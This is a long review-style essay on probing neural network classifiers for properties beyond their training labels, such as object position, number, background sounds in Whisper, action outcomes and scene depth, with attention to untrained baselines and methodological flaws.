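Suppose a researcher probes an AlexNet trained on the large letters and identifies the small letters correctly 40 per cent of the time (an invented figure). That is nine times chance, so the network encodes a property that was not in its labels. It is also well below the 60 per cent for random weights, so training has suppressed that property. The comparison with chance matters for privacy, because an eavesdropper can use the information wherever it came from. To find out what the network learned, a researcher needs the untrained baseline.

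The untrained network also helps in interpreting differences between layers. In trained AlexNets, non-target properties became harder to decode from one fully connected layer to the next, but the same decline appeared with random weights, so the decline alone doesn't show that training caused the network to discard those properties. Hermann and Lampinen had narrowed these layers to 95 units for Navon and 29 for Trifeature, and they left open how much the width mattered.

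Accuracy also has a ceiling. The probe already decoded colour perfectly from the untrained AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so training on colour could not have raised its accuracy there, though description length could still have shown an improvement.

### When two properties both predict the label

In natural data, several properties often predict the same label, and a network that needs only one may neglect the others. Hermann and Lampinen tested this by making two properties in the Trifeature dataset perfectly redundant. For example, every triangle was red and every trapezoid was orange. They then probed the trained networks with images in which the two properties varied independently.

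In both AlexNet and ResNet-50, colour always became much more decodable than shape, and shape much more decodable than texture. The order was the same in the untrained networks. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the less decodable property in each pair was even less decodable than before training, although it predicted the label perfectly. A correlation with the label therefore does not guarantee that training will make a property more decodable.

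When one property determined the label and a second matched it between 10 and 80 per cent of the time, the second was generally no more decodable from the trained network than from the untrained one. At 90 per cent, it was slightly more decodable.

A network can rely more on the less predictive of two features. Hermann and Lampinen trained small networks on strings of 32 binary digits that contained an easy feature, which a single linear layer can compute, and a hard one, which depends on whether two digits differ. The networks relied more on the easy feature when it matched the label 80 per cent of the time and the hard one matched it 90 per cent. A linear probe of the untrained networks could decode the easy feature with about 75 per cent accuracy, where chance is 50, but could not decode the hard one.

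The easy feature could be decoded fairly well even when it was useless for the task, but the hard feature could be decoded reliably only when the network used it. Using a nonlinear probe with eight times as many examples as the network's training set helped little. If this holds more widely, decoding a complicated non-target variable is better evidence that training built it than decoding a simple one, which may have been decodable before training.

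### Features that probes and similarity measures miss

Two features can be equally important to a network but differ greatly in how visible they are to a researcher. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to report an easy and a hard feature through separate outputs. The easy feature copied one input digit, and the hard one depended on whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned both perfectly. *Representation biases*, a 2025 follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, reports that the easy feature nevertheless accounted for over 50 per cent of the variance in the layer before the output, and the hard one for about 5 per cent.

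This was partly because the networks learned the easy feature first. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Features present in only 10 per cent of the examples also took up less variance than equally difficult ones found in half. On images, plain convolutional networks represented colour most strongly, while ResNets represented shape most strongly, even though they learned colour more easily.

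Methods that look for the largest sources of variation can therefore miss a feature entirely. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the two directions of greatest variance in one network's representation, the network's accuracy stayed perfect on the easy feature but fell to chance on the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature did not recover until they kept at least four directions.

Measures of similarity between networks have the same bias. Representational similarity analysis records how differently a network responds to each pair of inputs, then correlates these differences across networks. Two networks that had both learned hard features could look less similar to each other than to a network that had learned only easy ones. On Trifeature, Hermann and Lampinen found that networks trained on one property resembled untrained networks more than they resembled networks trained on another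 property. A high similarity score is therefore weak evidence that two classifiers encode the same non-target variables.

Linear probes are less affected because they can give a weak signal a large weight, though a strong penalty on large weights limits this. Correlations in the probe's data can also mislead. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on frozen representations to predict a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one. A probe trained to detect a complicated variable may likewise rely on a simpler one correlated with it.

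Kutluozen and colleagues recommend reporting how much of a representation's variance the variable explains, alongside the probe's accuracy. In their cartoon scenes, the figures' positions explained 19 per cent of the variance in the trained DeiT and 2 per cent in the untrained one, a much larger ratio than the probe scores suggested. But this measure also needs an untrained baseline. On simple images of a single object against a plain background, properties such as size and colour explained 39 per cent of the variance in an untrained ResNet-50 and 8 per cent in a trained one. In such images these properties account for most of the differences between pixels, so a random network whose representation stays close to its input represents them strongly without having learned anything.

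## What probes find in classifiers of images and speech

Much of the evidence about what classifiers encode beyond their labels comes from neuroscience. Neuroscientists use image networks as models of the visual system, so they often test networks and brains on the same pictures. Speech researchers have run similar tests on a network that transcribes recordings. The studies differ in what they compare the network with, so some support stronger claims than others.

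| Variable | What the network learned to do | Main comparison | Strongest claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, size and pose of an object | Name objects | The same network earlier in training | Enhanced by training |
| Contrast and edge orientation | Name objects | Random weights | Enhanced in early layers and suppressed in late ones, for single units |
| Number of dots | Name objects | Random weights | Present, with no clear gain from training |
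| Number of objects in realistic scenes | Name objects | Random weights | Enhanced by training |
| Background sounds | Transcribe speech | Other speech recognisers | Linearly decodable |

None of these studies changed the representation of the variable and checked whether the network's own output changed, so none of them establishes use.

### Position, size and pose

Monkeys and humans recognise objects with the ventral visual stream, a chain of brain areas that runs from V1 through V4 to the inferior temporal cortex, or IT. Neurons further along the chain respond to larger parts of the visual field. Many researchers expected these neurons to carry more information about an object's category and less about its position, since a cell that responds to a car wherever it appears cannot indicate where the car is. The same argument applies to a network that names objects, because the right name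 does not depend on where the object is.

*Using Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Deep Neural Networks to Uncover Principles of Brain Representation* (Yamins, 2017) describes an experiment by Yamins, Hong, Majaj and DiCarlo that found the opposite. They made 5,760 images from 64 three-dimensional objects in eight categories, such as boats, chairs and faces. Each object appeared against a photograph unrelated to its category. Its position, size and pose varied slightly in 640 of the images and much more in the rest.

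In one study, researchers trained a convolutional network on ImageNet photographs, leaving out the eight categories in their test images. They used probes to estimate properties of the test objects from the network's representations. As the network improved at naming categories, the probes improved at estimating horizontal position, size and rotation. These properties also became easier to decode with each successive layer of the six-layer network.

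The architecture stayed the same, so the improvement came from training. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, by contrast, training usually made non-target properties less decodable.

The backgrounds probably explain much of the difference. Yamins concludes that properties such as position are "not that low-level" when objects and backgrounds are complex. To locate a boat pasted onto a photograph of a street, a system has to tell the boat from the street, which a linear probe on the pixels cannot do well. Features that distinguish boats from their surroundings can also indicate where the boat is. In the cartoon scenes of Kutluozen and colleagues, a probe could predict the figures' positions almost perfectly from the pixels of shrunken images, so training could add little.

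Recordings from monkeys support this explanation. The group recorded from about 300 sites in V4 and IT while macaques viewed the same images. Linear readouts from IT estimated every property better than readouts from V4, a simple model of V1, or the pixels. When the researchers switched to the simple patterns that neuroscientists use to map which part of the visual field a cell responds to, the V1 model estimated position and orientation better than both V4 and IT.

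The experiment does not show that position was unrelated to the labels during training. Objects appeared at random positions in the test images, but the network learned from ordinary photographs, where some kinds of object may tend to appear in particular places or at particular sizes. Position may also help in recognising objects in clutter. *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations* (2024) instead examines networks trained on the spatial variables themselves.

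### Properties that fade in later layers

Other studies have found that representations of non-target properties weaken before the end of the network. *Limits to visual representational correspondence* (2021) summarises one such result from 14 convolutional networks. The representation of an object's identity grew stronger through the layers, while the representation of other properties increased sharply and then declined in the later layers.

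The same researchers found that the representation of non-identity properties declined along the human ventral stream, whereas in the monkey recordings these properties became easier to decode. The two groups therefore disagree about brains as well as networks. Differences in network architecture cannot explain both disagreements, so the pictures and measurement methods are worth examining.

Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues (2022), in *Prune and distill*, measured simpler properties in VGG-16, an image network with 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. They showed 1,500 ImageNet photographs to a trained copy and a copy with random weights, and sampled 250 units from each layer they examined. Each unit in a convolutional layer responds to one patch of the image. For every unit, they calculated how much its activation revealed about the brightness, contrast, main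 edge orientation or main corner of its patch:

U = average over units of I(X; Y) / H(X)

X is the property of the patch, Y is the unit's activation, I(X; Y) is the mutual information between them, and H(X) is the entropy of X, which measures how uncertain X is before Y is known. U is 0 if single units carry no information about the property and 1 if each unit determines it completely.

Deeper layers held less information about brightness, and training removed much of it in the first layer. A small filter with random weights often has mostly positive or mostly negative weights, so its output follows the brightness of the patch. Training tends to produce filters whose positive and negative weights nearly cancel. For example, a filter that subtracts one pixel from its neighbour gives zero on any uniform patch, however bright, but responds strongly to an edge.

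In the early layers, units of the trained network carried more information about contrast than units of the random network. This information peaked at the third convolutional layer, then fell below the random network's level. Information about orientation peaked at the fifth layer and also ended below the random network's level. Information about corners peaked at the fifth layer too, but fell more gradually.

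To find out whether training caused the decline, Muratore and colleagues built hybrid networks with trained weights up to a certain layer and random weights after it. In these hybrids, information about contrast kept growing through the random convolutional layers and dropped only near the end, so training caused the decline in the fully trained network. Information about orientation also dropped sharply when the layers after the fifth were random, so the architecture accounted for part of that loss, but training the later layers reduced the information further.

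The results of Yamins and of Muratore and colleagues look contradictory, but they differ in the layers, the pictures and the measure.

Depth could explain part of the difference. The network in Yamins's experiment had six layers, while the 14 networks included much deeper ones, such as GoogLeNet. A property could become more decodable through six layers and still fade in the last layers of a deeper network, where the representation becomes more specialised for the labels. *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zeman, Ritchie and colleagues, 2020) used pictures in which shape and category varied separately. Early layers encoded shape, and category information peaked at the final fully connected layer in every architecture tested. Depth explains the fading of contrast poorly, however, because contrast began to fade after only three layers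 of VGG-16.

The results also depend on which property is probed. An object's position in a cluttered scene is hard to compute from pixels, and the features that reveal it also help to recognise the object. Contrast is easy to compute, and early layers can use it to find edges, after which later layers may have little need for it. Muratore and colleagues suggest that features needed to build more abstract ones could become useless, or even harmful, deeper in the network.

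Whether a property seems to be lost may depend most on whether we measure single units or the whole layer. A property can disappear from single units and remain perfectly decodable from the whole layer. Suppose one unit's activation is p + n and another's is n, where p is the property and n is a large quantity unrelated to it. Neither unit alone carries much information about p, but a linear probe can subtract the second from the first and recover p exactly. The loss of contrast from single units in VGG-16 therefore doesn't show that contrast can't be decoded by a probe on the whole layer.

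For the same reason, information in single units can increase with depth without violating the data processing inequality, which applies to whole layers. The patches also grow, from 3 × 3 pixels in the first layer to the entire image in late layers, so "contrast" refers to a different quantity at each depth. Comparing trained and random weights at the same layer avoids this problem.

Current evidence suggests that training a network on categories can make the position of an object in clutter easier to decode. It can also concentrate simpler properties in single units in early layers, then disperse or remove them in later ones. Neither pattern holds for non-target variables in general. A researcher could settle how training affects the encoding of position and contrast by fitting the same linear probes at every layer of one deep network, before and after training, on both plain and cluttered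 pictures.

### Number

Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder reported in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network* (2019) that an object classifier had developed something like the number sense of humans and animals. They trained a convolutional network on ImageNet's thousand categories, and it classified 49.9 per cent of new photographs correctly. They then removed its final classification layers and showed it 336 pictures, each containing 1 to 30 dots or other small shapes.

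The pictures came in three sets, each with seven pictures for each of 16 numbers. In the first set, the dots varied in size and spacing. In the second, the total area and density of the dots were the same for every number. The third used various shapes, spread over an area with the same outer boundary. These controls were meant to prevent a unit that responded to the amount of black on the page from being mistaken for a number detector.

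The researchers counted a unit as number-selective if its response varied significantly with number (p < 0.01) but not with set, and if the two had no significant interaction. In the last convolutional layer, 3,601 of 37,632 units (9.6 per cent) met these criteria. Each responded most strongly to a preferred number and less to numbers further away, much like neurons recorded in monkeys.

Nasr and colleagues then fed the responses of these units into a small two-layer network and trained it to judge whether two pictures contained the same number of items. The network was right on 81 per cent of new pairs, where chance was 50 per cent. The units also responded more weakly to their preferred numbers on the pairs the network got wrong. These tests show that the units carry information about number, but not that the object classifier used that information to name objects.

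Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, rejected the claim on two grounds. When they repeated the analysis with 20 pictures instead of seven for each combination of number and set, only about 2 per cent of units counted as number-selective, and with 80 pictures none did. They also applied the original test to the same architecture with random weights, and 12.8 per cent of its units passed, more than in the trained network.

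The result for random weights is the more damaging of the two, because it means the 9.6 per cent figure is not evidence that learning to recognise objects produced number-selective units.

The disappearance of the units is harder to interpret. Zhang and Wu attribute the original finding to testing so many units with so few pictures. But a unit with random responses would pass the three-part test only about 1 per cent of the time (0.01 × 0.99 × 0.99), which would give about 370 units instead of 3,601. Neither paper includes this calculation, which assumes the statistical test's error rates are accurate for these units. If they are, most of the units were responding to something that changed with number.

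That something may not be number itself. Splitting one dot into four smaller dots with the same total area doubles the total length of their outlines, so a unit that responds to edges will respond differently to different numbers of dots even when the total area is fixed. It will also respond somewhat differently to the three sets, and a larger sample will make that difference significant, which disqualifies the unit. The vanishing percentage is consistent with many units responding partly to number, or to its visual correlates, and none responding to number alone.

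The test can be passed. When Zhang and Wu trained the same architecture to report the number of items, 68.4 per cent of units were number-selective, and about 60 per cent still were with 100 pictures per combination. Even this network's accuracy depended on how the items looked. When the items' sizes varied 50 per cent more than in training, the network was still right 95 per cent of the time for one item, but only 36 per cent for 30.

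Other work confirmed that number selectivity can appear without training. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, shuffled the weights within each convolutional layer of a trained AlexNet. Number-selective units still appeared, even though shuffling destroyed the learned filters and preserved only each layer's weight values.

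Training may still change how number-selective units behave. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* (2021) compares trained and untrained versions of an object classifier. The number-selective units in the untrained version mostly preferred numbers near the ends of the range, and their average responses were more variable. In the trained version, more of the units preferred numbers in the middle, a difference that would not show up in a simple count of selective units.

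All these experiments used abstract patterns that look nothing like the photographs the networks trained on. Groot and Alhama (2025) used pictures of everyday objects for both training and testing to check whether this mismatch was why selectivity disappeared in larger samples.

The best evidence that training a network to classify objects makes number more decodable also comes from realistic pictures. *Trained deep neural network models of the ventral visual pathway encode numerosity* (2024) used computer-generated scenes with varying objects and backgrounds. Linear readouts from the later convolutional layers of object classifiers could estimate number across different objects and scenes. Untrained networks did not support such estimates and mainly captured low-level visual features.

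The results for number therefore resemble those for position. In simple dot patterns, random filters already provide useful cues, and training has no clear benefit. In realistic scenes, a network has to separate objects from their surroundings before it can count them, and training on categories appears to help. The more modest claim that object classifiers encode approximate number has held up well, unlike the original claim about dedicated number detectors.

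### Faces

Untrained networks also complicate claims about faces. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (2021) reports that networks with random weights contain units that respond selectively to faces. The study also tested the thousand ImageNet categories and found units selective for 39 of them. In its most closely examined example, the gazania, a flower, the units responded more to intact pictures than to scrambled ones, which suggests that they were not merely detecting local parts of the image.

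Because face-selective units also appear in random networks, a researcher who finds one in an object classifier can't assume that training created it. But this doesn't mean that training adds nothing. A unit can respond more to faces than to other objects on average without reliably separating them, and having units selective for 39 categories is much less than being able to classify images into a thousand.

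A network could identify people perfectly while ignoring lighting, background and pose, because the correct name is the same in every picture of a person. However, Song and Shmatikov's photo-album network, which was trained to recognise individual people, retained enough about each picture for an attacker to tell, much more often than by guessing, whether two heads came from the same photograph. The network's ImageNet layers and identity labels could account for some of this information, so the result is weak evidence about what identity training produced.

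### Background sounds in a speech recogniser

A speech recogniser learns from recordings paired with transcripts, so it is supervised, but it outputs a sequence of words rather than one category for the whole recording. Its representation therefore has to preserve what happens over time. Whisper, a recogniser from OpenAI, represents ten seconds of audio as 500 vectors of 1,280 numbers each. This leaves far more room for non-target variables than the single vector at the end of many image classifiers.

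Background noise seems like something a speech recogniser should discard, since the correct transcript is the same whether or not it is raining. Engineers have therefore often tried to make speech representations insensitive to noise. Whisper transcribes noisy speech unusually well, so one might expect its representation to contain little information about the noise.

Gong, Khurana and colleagues (2023), in *Whisper-AT*, found that it contains a great deal. They froze Whisper and trained linear probes to identify sounds from ESC-50, a collection of 2,000 five-second recordings in 50 classes. Chance accuracy is 2 per cent. They tested several other recognisers in the same way, with these results for probes that averaged the representations over time:

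| Frozen recogniser | Layers available to the probe | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper-Large | Last | 87.0 |
| Whisper-Large | Weighted average of all | 90.2 |
| HuBERT X-Large | Weighted average of all | 82.2 |
| wav2vec2-Large-Robust | Weighted average of all | 78.5 |

AST, a network trained specifically to recognise sounds, reached 88.8 per cent, so the 50 classes were about as easy to identify from Whisper's layers as with AST. Background sounds became harder to decode in the deeper layers of the other speech recognisers, but even Whisper's deepest layer encoded them well.

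The probe's design made a bigger difference on AudioSet, a harder collection of YouTube clips with 527 sound labels. Gong and colleagues scored the probes by mean average precision, which is higher when clips that contain a sound rank above clips that do not. A linear probe on the last layer scored 20.3, and one on a weighted average of all the layers scored 32.4. A more elaborate decoder that could use different moments and layers for different sounds reached 42.1, not far below AST's 45.9. Much of the information was in Whisper, but a linear probe could not recover it from the last layer averaged over time.

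The comparison with other recognisers does not show what caused this, because the models differed in both training method and recordings. HuBERT and wav2vec2 learned largely by predicting hidden parts of unlabelled speech, while Whisper learned from 680,000 hours of recordings with transcripts. Whisper's recordings came from the internet and covered many environments, whereas developers have often trained other recognisers on clean audiobook readings. Gong and colleagues consider the larger and more varied training data the main difference.

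Probing a copy of Whisper with random weights would be a useful baseline, as would probing the spectrogram, which shows how a recording's energy is distributed across frequencies over time. Rain and a barking dog look very different in a spectrogram, so some of the 87 per cent may reflect information that was easy to read before the first trained layer. Without these baselines, the results show that background sounds can be linearly decoded from Whisper, but not that training made them easier to decode.

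Some of Whisper's training labels may also have described sounds. Whisper was trained only on transcripts, with no separate labels for sounds, but subtitles on the internet sometimes include notes such as "applause" or "music". Any notes that remained in the training data would have acted as sound labels. The training set is not public, so outside researchers cannot count how many remained. Such notes would be a more likely explanation for music or applause than for most of the 50 sounds in ESC-50.

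Gong and colleagues also argued that Whisper uses this information, by identifying the type of noise and then transcribing the speech accordingly. For each sound, they measured how much Whisper's word error rate rose when they increased the noise from a hundredth to ten times the power of the speech, and compared this with how well a probe on the last layer could identify the sound. The error rate generally rose less for sounds that the probe identified more accurately. It rose a lot for most of the sounds that the probe could not identify, and also for some that the probe could.

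They took this as evidence that Whisper must be able to recognise a sound to withstand it, though recognising it is not sufficient. But the same pattern could arise if some sounds are less like speech. A sound with a distinctive pattern of frequencies would be easy for a probe to identify and would also interfere less with words, even if Whisper made no use of the sound's identity. The probe was also tested on sounds without any speech, so its accuracy does not show how well Whisper encodes noise while someone is talking. A direct test would be to replace Whisper's representation of one noise with that of another, leave the speech unchanged, and see whether the transcript gets worse.

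## Judging claims about outcomes, intentions and physical properties

Researchers have also claimed that classifiers encode how an action turned out, whether a person meant to do it, or whether a pile of objects is about to fall. These properties usually come with visible signs, such as fallen bowling pins or a person on the ground. A probe can therefore score well by detecting these signs, even if the network represents nothing more abstract.

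### A strike and a gutter ball

Kinetics-400 is a collection of short videos labelled with 400 human actions. The label "bowling" covers every throw, whether or not it hits a pin. In *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose*, Chereddy (2026) asked whether a video transformer trained on these labels also represents the outcome of a throw. Each of its 12 layers has an attention block, which moves information between parts of the video, and an MLP block, which processes each part separately. Chereddy compared the network's activations on two ten-second videos, one of a strike and one of a gutter ball. The network classified both as bowling, with scores of 17.0 and 16.5.

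A linear probe distinguished the two bowling videos with 100 per cent accuracy from layer 0 onwards. Chereddy called this a failed experiment because the probe could be identifying each video by superficial details. The videos may differ in bowler, lane, lighting and camera angle, and any of these differences would be enough to tell them apart. With only one video per outcome, the outcome correlates perfectly with every other difference between the videos, so no analysis of these two videos can separate the outcome from those differences.

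Chereddy then subtracted one video's activations from the other's and measured the length, or norm, of the difference. It rose from about 75 at layer 5 to over 250 at layer 11. Chereddy took the late rise as a sign that the network was computing something abstract, since superficial differences would be present from the start. But each layer of a transformer adds its output to its input, so even superficial differences between two videos can grow with depth. To interpret the rise, we would need a control pair with the same outcome, such as two strikes at different alleys. If the norm rose just as much for that pair, the original rise would not be evidence that the network encodes the outcome.

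The network's other category scores also differed between the videos. "Throwing ball" scored 9.0 for the strike and 6.4 for the gutter ball, and the third-ranked category was "playing cricket" for the strike and "headbutting" for the gutter ball. The last layer's activations determine these scores, so the activations had to differ even if the network did not represent success or failure.

Chereddy's third test used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. Chereddy copied the output of one block at a time from the strike run into the gutter run, then calculated how much of the difference at layer 11 this restored:

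Recovery = 100% × (‖Δ_patch‖ / ‖Δ_strike‖) × sign(Δ_patch · Δ_strike)

Δ_strike is the original difference between the two runs, and Δ_patch is the change that the copied block made to the gutter run. Recovery was 38 to 54 per cent for attention blocks and 42 to 60 per cent for MLP blocks. Chereddy concluded that attention gathers the evidence and the MLP blocks combine it into a concept of success.

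This score compares the lengths of the two changes but depends very little on their directions. Suppose Δ_strike is (10, 0) and Δ_patch is (1, 6). The patch has moved the activations a tenth of the way towards the strike run and much further sideways, but its recovery score is √37/10, or 61 per cent. A measure that accounts for direction, (Δ_patch · Δ_strike) / ‖Δ_strike‖², gives 10 per cent. All 14 published scores are positive, so the patches probably moved the activations somewhat towards those of the strike video. We cannot determine from the scores how far they moved, or whether the shift was related to the outcome. The scores also measure a change in layer 11, so they do not show that the network uses the outcome to choose a category.

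Chereddy also deleted the 10 per cent of video patches that contributed most to the "bowling" score. The score fell by only 0.34 for the strike and 0.02 for the gutter ball, which Chereddy took as evidence that the outcome signal operates independently of classification. But Chereddy did not measure the outcome signal after the deletion, so the test shows only that the network can recognise bowling from the rest of the video.

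Chereddy acknowledges that the study covers one pair of videos and one network, and that the supposed outcome circuit might depend on features such as background textures. The paper still calls the result an existence proof of "hidden cognition". If the circuit might be responding to the background, the study has not shown that the network represents the outcome.

A convincing experiment would need several hundred throws at many alleys, including strikes and gutter balls by the same bowlers on the same lanes. Researchers would train the probe on some alleys and test it on others. They would also run the probe on an untrained copy of the network and on any weights the video training started from. To find out whether the network can anticipate the outcome, they would end some clips just before the ball reaches the pins.

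A bowling probe could still pass these tests on full clips by detecting fallen pins, so the researchers should also test it, without retraining, on successful and missed basketball shots. If it worked there, the network would probably represent something more general than the state of the pins. The norm and patching measurements would need the same range of videos, with same-outcome pairs as controls.

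### Robot attempts that end in failure

*Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (Rogers, Lin and Brown, 2026) studied outcomes with far more data. It used OpenVLA, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. OpenVLA learned by imitating demonstrations, so its training labels were movements, not outcomes. The researchers ran it on ten simulated household tasks from 50 starting positions each, and 51.6 per cent of the 500 attempts succeeded. They then trained linear classifiers to predict from the network's activations whether an attempt would fail.

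On 95 held-out attempts, the AUC was 0.80 across all time steps. It was 0.68 in the first 80 steps and 0.75 between steps 240 and 319.

Elapsed time explains part of the overall AUC of 0.80. An attempt ends when it succeeds and otherwise runs to the limit of 520 steps, so one still running at step 450 will probably fail. Rogers and colleagues addressed this by training a separate predictor for each time step and comparing its accuracy with that of always guessing the most common outcome at that step. But the overall AUC pools all the steps, so predictors can raise it by giving higher probabilities of failure at later steps. The AUCs for shorter periods are less affected.

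The visible scene may explain much of the rest. The success rate was 80 per cent for putting a book in a desk caddy but only 12 per cent for putting two moka pots on a stove. A predictor that used only each task's published success rate would have an accuracy of 64 per cent and an AUC of 0.70 over the 500 attempts. (This calculation is not in the paper.) The network's AUC of 0.68 in the first 80 steps is no better. The activations came from layer 0 and were averaged over the image, so they could easily have encoded which objects were in view, and therefore which task it was. The held-out attempts used the same ten tasks, so testing on them does not rule this out.

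Rogers and colleagues also tested whether they could predict failure while the robot could still recover. They restored saved simulator states and ran four continuations from each to estimate when success had become very unlikely. Before that point, predictions from the raw activations had an AUC of 0.65 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.57 to 0.74). The AUC was 0.71 using features from a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses the activations as features with only a few active at once. The researchers compared failures with successes at matching times, which controls for elapsed time but not for the task.

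The same problem affects the individual features that the researchers linked to failure. For each of three features, the 30 attempts that activated it most strongly all came from the moka-pot task, and 29 of them failed. But 44 of the 50 attempts at that task failed, so a random 30 would include about 26 failures. The researchers searched 2,048 features, so finding a few with 29 failures is not surprising.

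A fourth feature is more interesting because the 30 attempts that activated it most strongly came from four tasks, and 29 of those attempts failed. It was often strongly active when the robot was almost motionless near the object it was supposed to move. This could be a useful warning sign, but a stuck arm is also visible to the camera. To show that the activations add information, researchers would need to compare attempts within the same task and test the activations against a baseline that predicts failure from the elapsed time and the arm's recent movements.

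### Intentional and accidental actions

For *Oops! Predicting Unintentional Action in Video*, Epstein, Chen and Vondrick (2019) collected 20,338 clips from compilations of people's mishaps. Human annotators marked the moment when each action started to go wrong for much of the collection. The researchers divided the videos into one-second windows and trained classifiers to label each window as intentional, unintentional or the transition between them. They also tested how often each method located the transition to within one second.

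The researchers froze a network that had learned action categories from over 600,000 Kinetics videos and fitted a linear probe to it. For comparison, they did the same with a self-supervised network that had learned to judge whether a video had been sped up.

| Method | Windows classified correctly (%) | Transition located (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Kinetics network, frozen | 53.6 | 69.2 |
| Video-speed network, frozen | 53.4 | 65.3 |
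| Network without pretraining | 48.2 | 47.8 |
| Amount of motion | 44.0 | 50.7 |
| Always guessing the usual point, near the middle | – | 53.1 |
| Human annotator | – | 88.0 |

The published chance level for classification is 33.3 per cent, but transitions are much rarer than the other two classes. Always answering "unintentional" would be right 47 per cent of the time, based on the clip counts in *Leveraging Self-Supervised Training for Unintentional Action Recognition* (Duka, Kukleva and Schiele, 2022).

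In the original test, always answering "unintentional" would probably have been right slightly over 50 per cent of the time. Epstein and colleagues report that the video-speed network was right on 43.0 per cent of intentional windows, 43.5 per cent of transitions and 62.5 per cent of unintentional windows. Its overall accuracy of 53.4 per cent is possible only if 52 or 53 per cent of the windows were unintentional. By that standard, the Kinetics network barely beat the constant answer.

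The representations could still have contained relevant information. A constant answer would never identify an intentional window or a transition, and the video-speed network's average accuracy over the three categories was 50 per cent, where chance is 33. Epstein and colleagues did not publish this breakdown for the frozen Kinetics network, so the most useful comparison for it is with the network without pretraining. That network's layers evidently kept their random weights, since training them all raised its accuracy to 59.4 per cent. On this comparison, Kinetics training added five percentage points to accuracy in classification and 21 in locating the transition.

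The gain in locating the transition is substantial, but it may have little to do with intention. Accidents often involve abrupt movements and end with someone on the ground. Some of the Kinetics training labels even name accidents, such as "faceplanting" and "falling off bike". A better test would compare accidental falls with deliberate ones that look similar, such as stunts and dives.

Still images also reveal a good deal about intention. Duka and colleagues reached 58.4 per cent accuracy using frozen features from a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. These features could not represent movement because the network processed each frame separately. Accuracy rose to 69.6 per cent when they trained an added component to combine clips from across the video, even without their special pretraining. The order of events probably helped, since the intentional part of these videos comes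 before the accident.

This level of performance does not seem to require action labels either. The self-supervised network in *Memory-augmented Dense Predictive Coding for Video Representation Learning* (2020) reached 53.0 per cent with a linear classifier. *Self-supervised Learning for Unintentional Action Prediction* (2022) reports that its self-supervised network clearly outperformed frozen Kinetics features.

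In *Learning Goals from Failure*, Epstein and Vondrick (2020) went on to test whether representations contain people's goals. Annotators described what the person in each video was trying to do and what went wrong, and the researchers reduced each description to a subject, a verb and an object. They then trained linear decoders to predict these words from frozen networks.

Averaged over the three words, the Kinetics network's first guess was right 30.0 per cent of the time, compared with 30.4 per cent for a baseline called "random", which appears to be an untrained network. The Kinetics network was slightly better on subjects and verbs but worse on objects. When any of the top five guesses counted, it scored 63.2 per cent against the baseline's 51.3. Since the scores combine descriptions of goals and accidents, even this advantage is not clear evidence that the network encodes goals.

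Epstein and Vondrick also trained a network directly on the moments when actions went wrong, and it classified 77.9 per cent of the windows correctly. The videos therefore contain much more information about the distinction than a linear classifier could recover from the frozen Kinetics network. Because the new network was trained to make the distinction, its accuracy doesn't show that a network would learn it from other labels.

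### Depth and surface orientation

There is better evidence for the geometry of a scene. El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, trained probes on frozen image networks to estimate how far away each point in a photograph is and which way its surface faces. These are the results for indoor scenes, with depth counted as correct if the estimate is within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance:

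| Network | Training | Correct depth (%) | Orientation within 11.25° (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT III | Categories, ImageNet-22k | 86.9 | 39.6 |
| ConvNeXt | Categories, ImageNet-22k | 80.2 | 25.8 |
| iBOT | Self-supervised, ImageNet-22k | 85.0 | 54.5 |
| MAE | Self-supervised, ImageNet-1k | 67.9 | 44.6 |
| DINOv2 | Self-supervised, 142 million images | 93.4 | 62.0 |
| CLIP | Images with captions | 52.1 | 28.9 |

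DINOv2 did best on both properties, but it also trained on far more images than the ImageNet networks. DeiT III and iBOT make a fairer comparison because they have the same architecture and trained on the same collection. DeiT III, the classifier, was slightly better than iBOT on depth and much worse on surface orientation. But on photographs of single objects, it was better on orientation too, with 26.9 per cent against 22.8. These results do not support a general rule that self-supervised training encodes geometry better than training on categories.

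The probes were nonlinear and combined features from several layers, so the results do not show that depth is linearly decodable. El Banani and colleagues argue that they see no reason to expect a network to encode geometry linearly. More importantly, they did not test untrained networks. The floor at the bottom of an indoor photograph is usually close to the camera, so a probe can make reasonable guesses from position in the image alone. El Banani and colleagues suggest that the CLIP and MAE probes relied largely on such rough rules.

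A network that estimates depth well may still not represent objects in three dimensions. El Banani and colleagues used networks' representations to match points between two photographs of the same object. With features from the third quarter of DeiT III's layers, 84 per cent of matches were accurate when the viewpoints were less than 30 degrees apart, but 27 per cent were accurate when they were 90 to 120 degrees apart. The network appears to encode the visible surface better than the object's full shape.

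*From Edges to Depth* (Sanghavi, 2026) supplied the missing untrained baseline for a transformer trained on ImageNet categories. A linear probe estimated the average depth of each small patch of an indoor photograph. Its typical error was 0.88 metres with the trained network and about 1.07 metres with random weights, so training reduced the error by 18 per cent. At the last layer, the errors were 0.99 and 1.09 metres. Depth therefore became harder to decode towards the end of the trained network, as other properties did in the deep networks described earlier, but it was still easier to decode than in the untrained network.

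Sanghavi also found that a probe for the boundaries between objects worked best at layer 5, and concluded that the network represents depth two or three layers later. But the published depth error is the same at layers 5 and 8 (0.0875, in units of ten metres), so the data do not support a clear delay.

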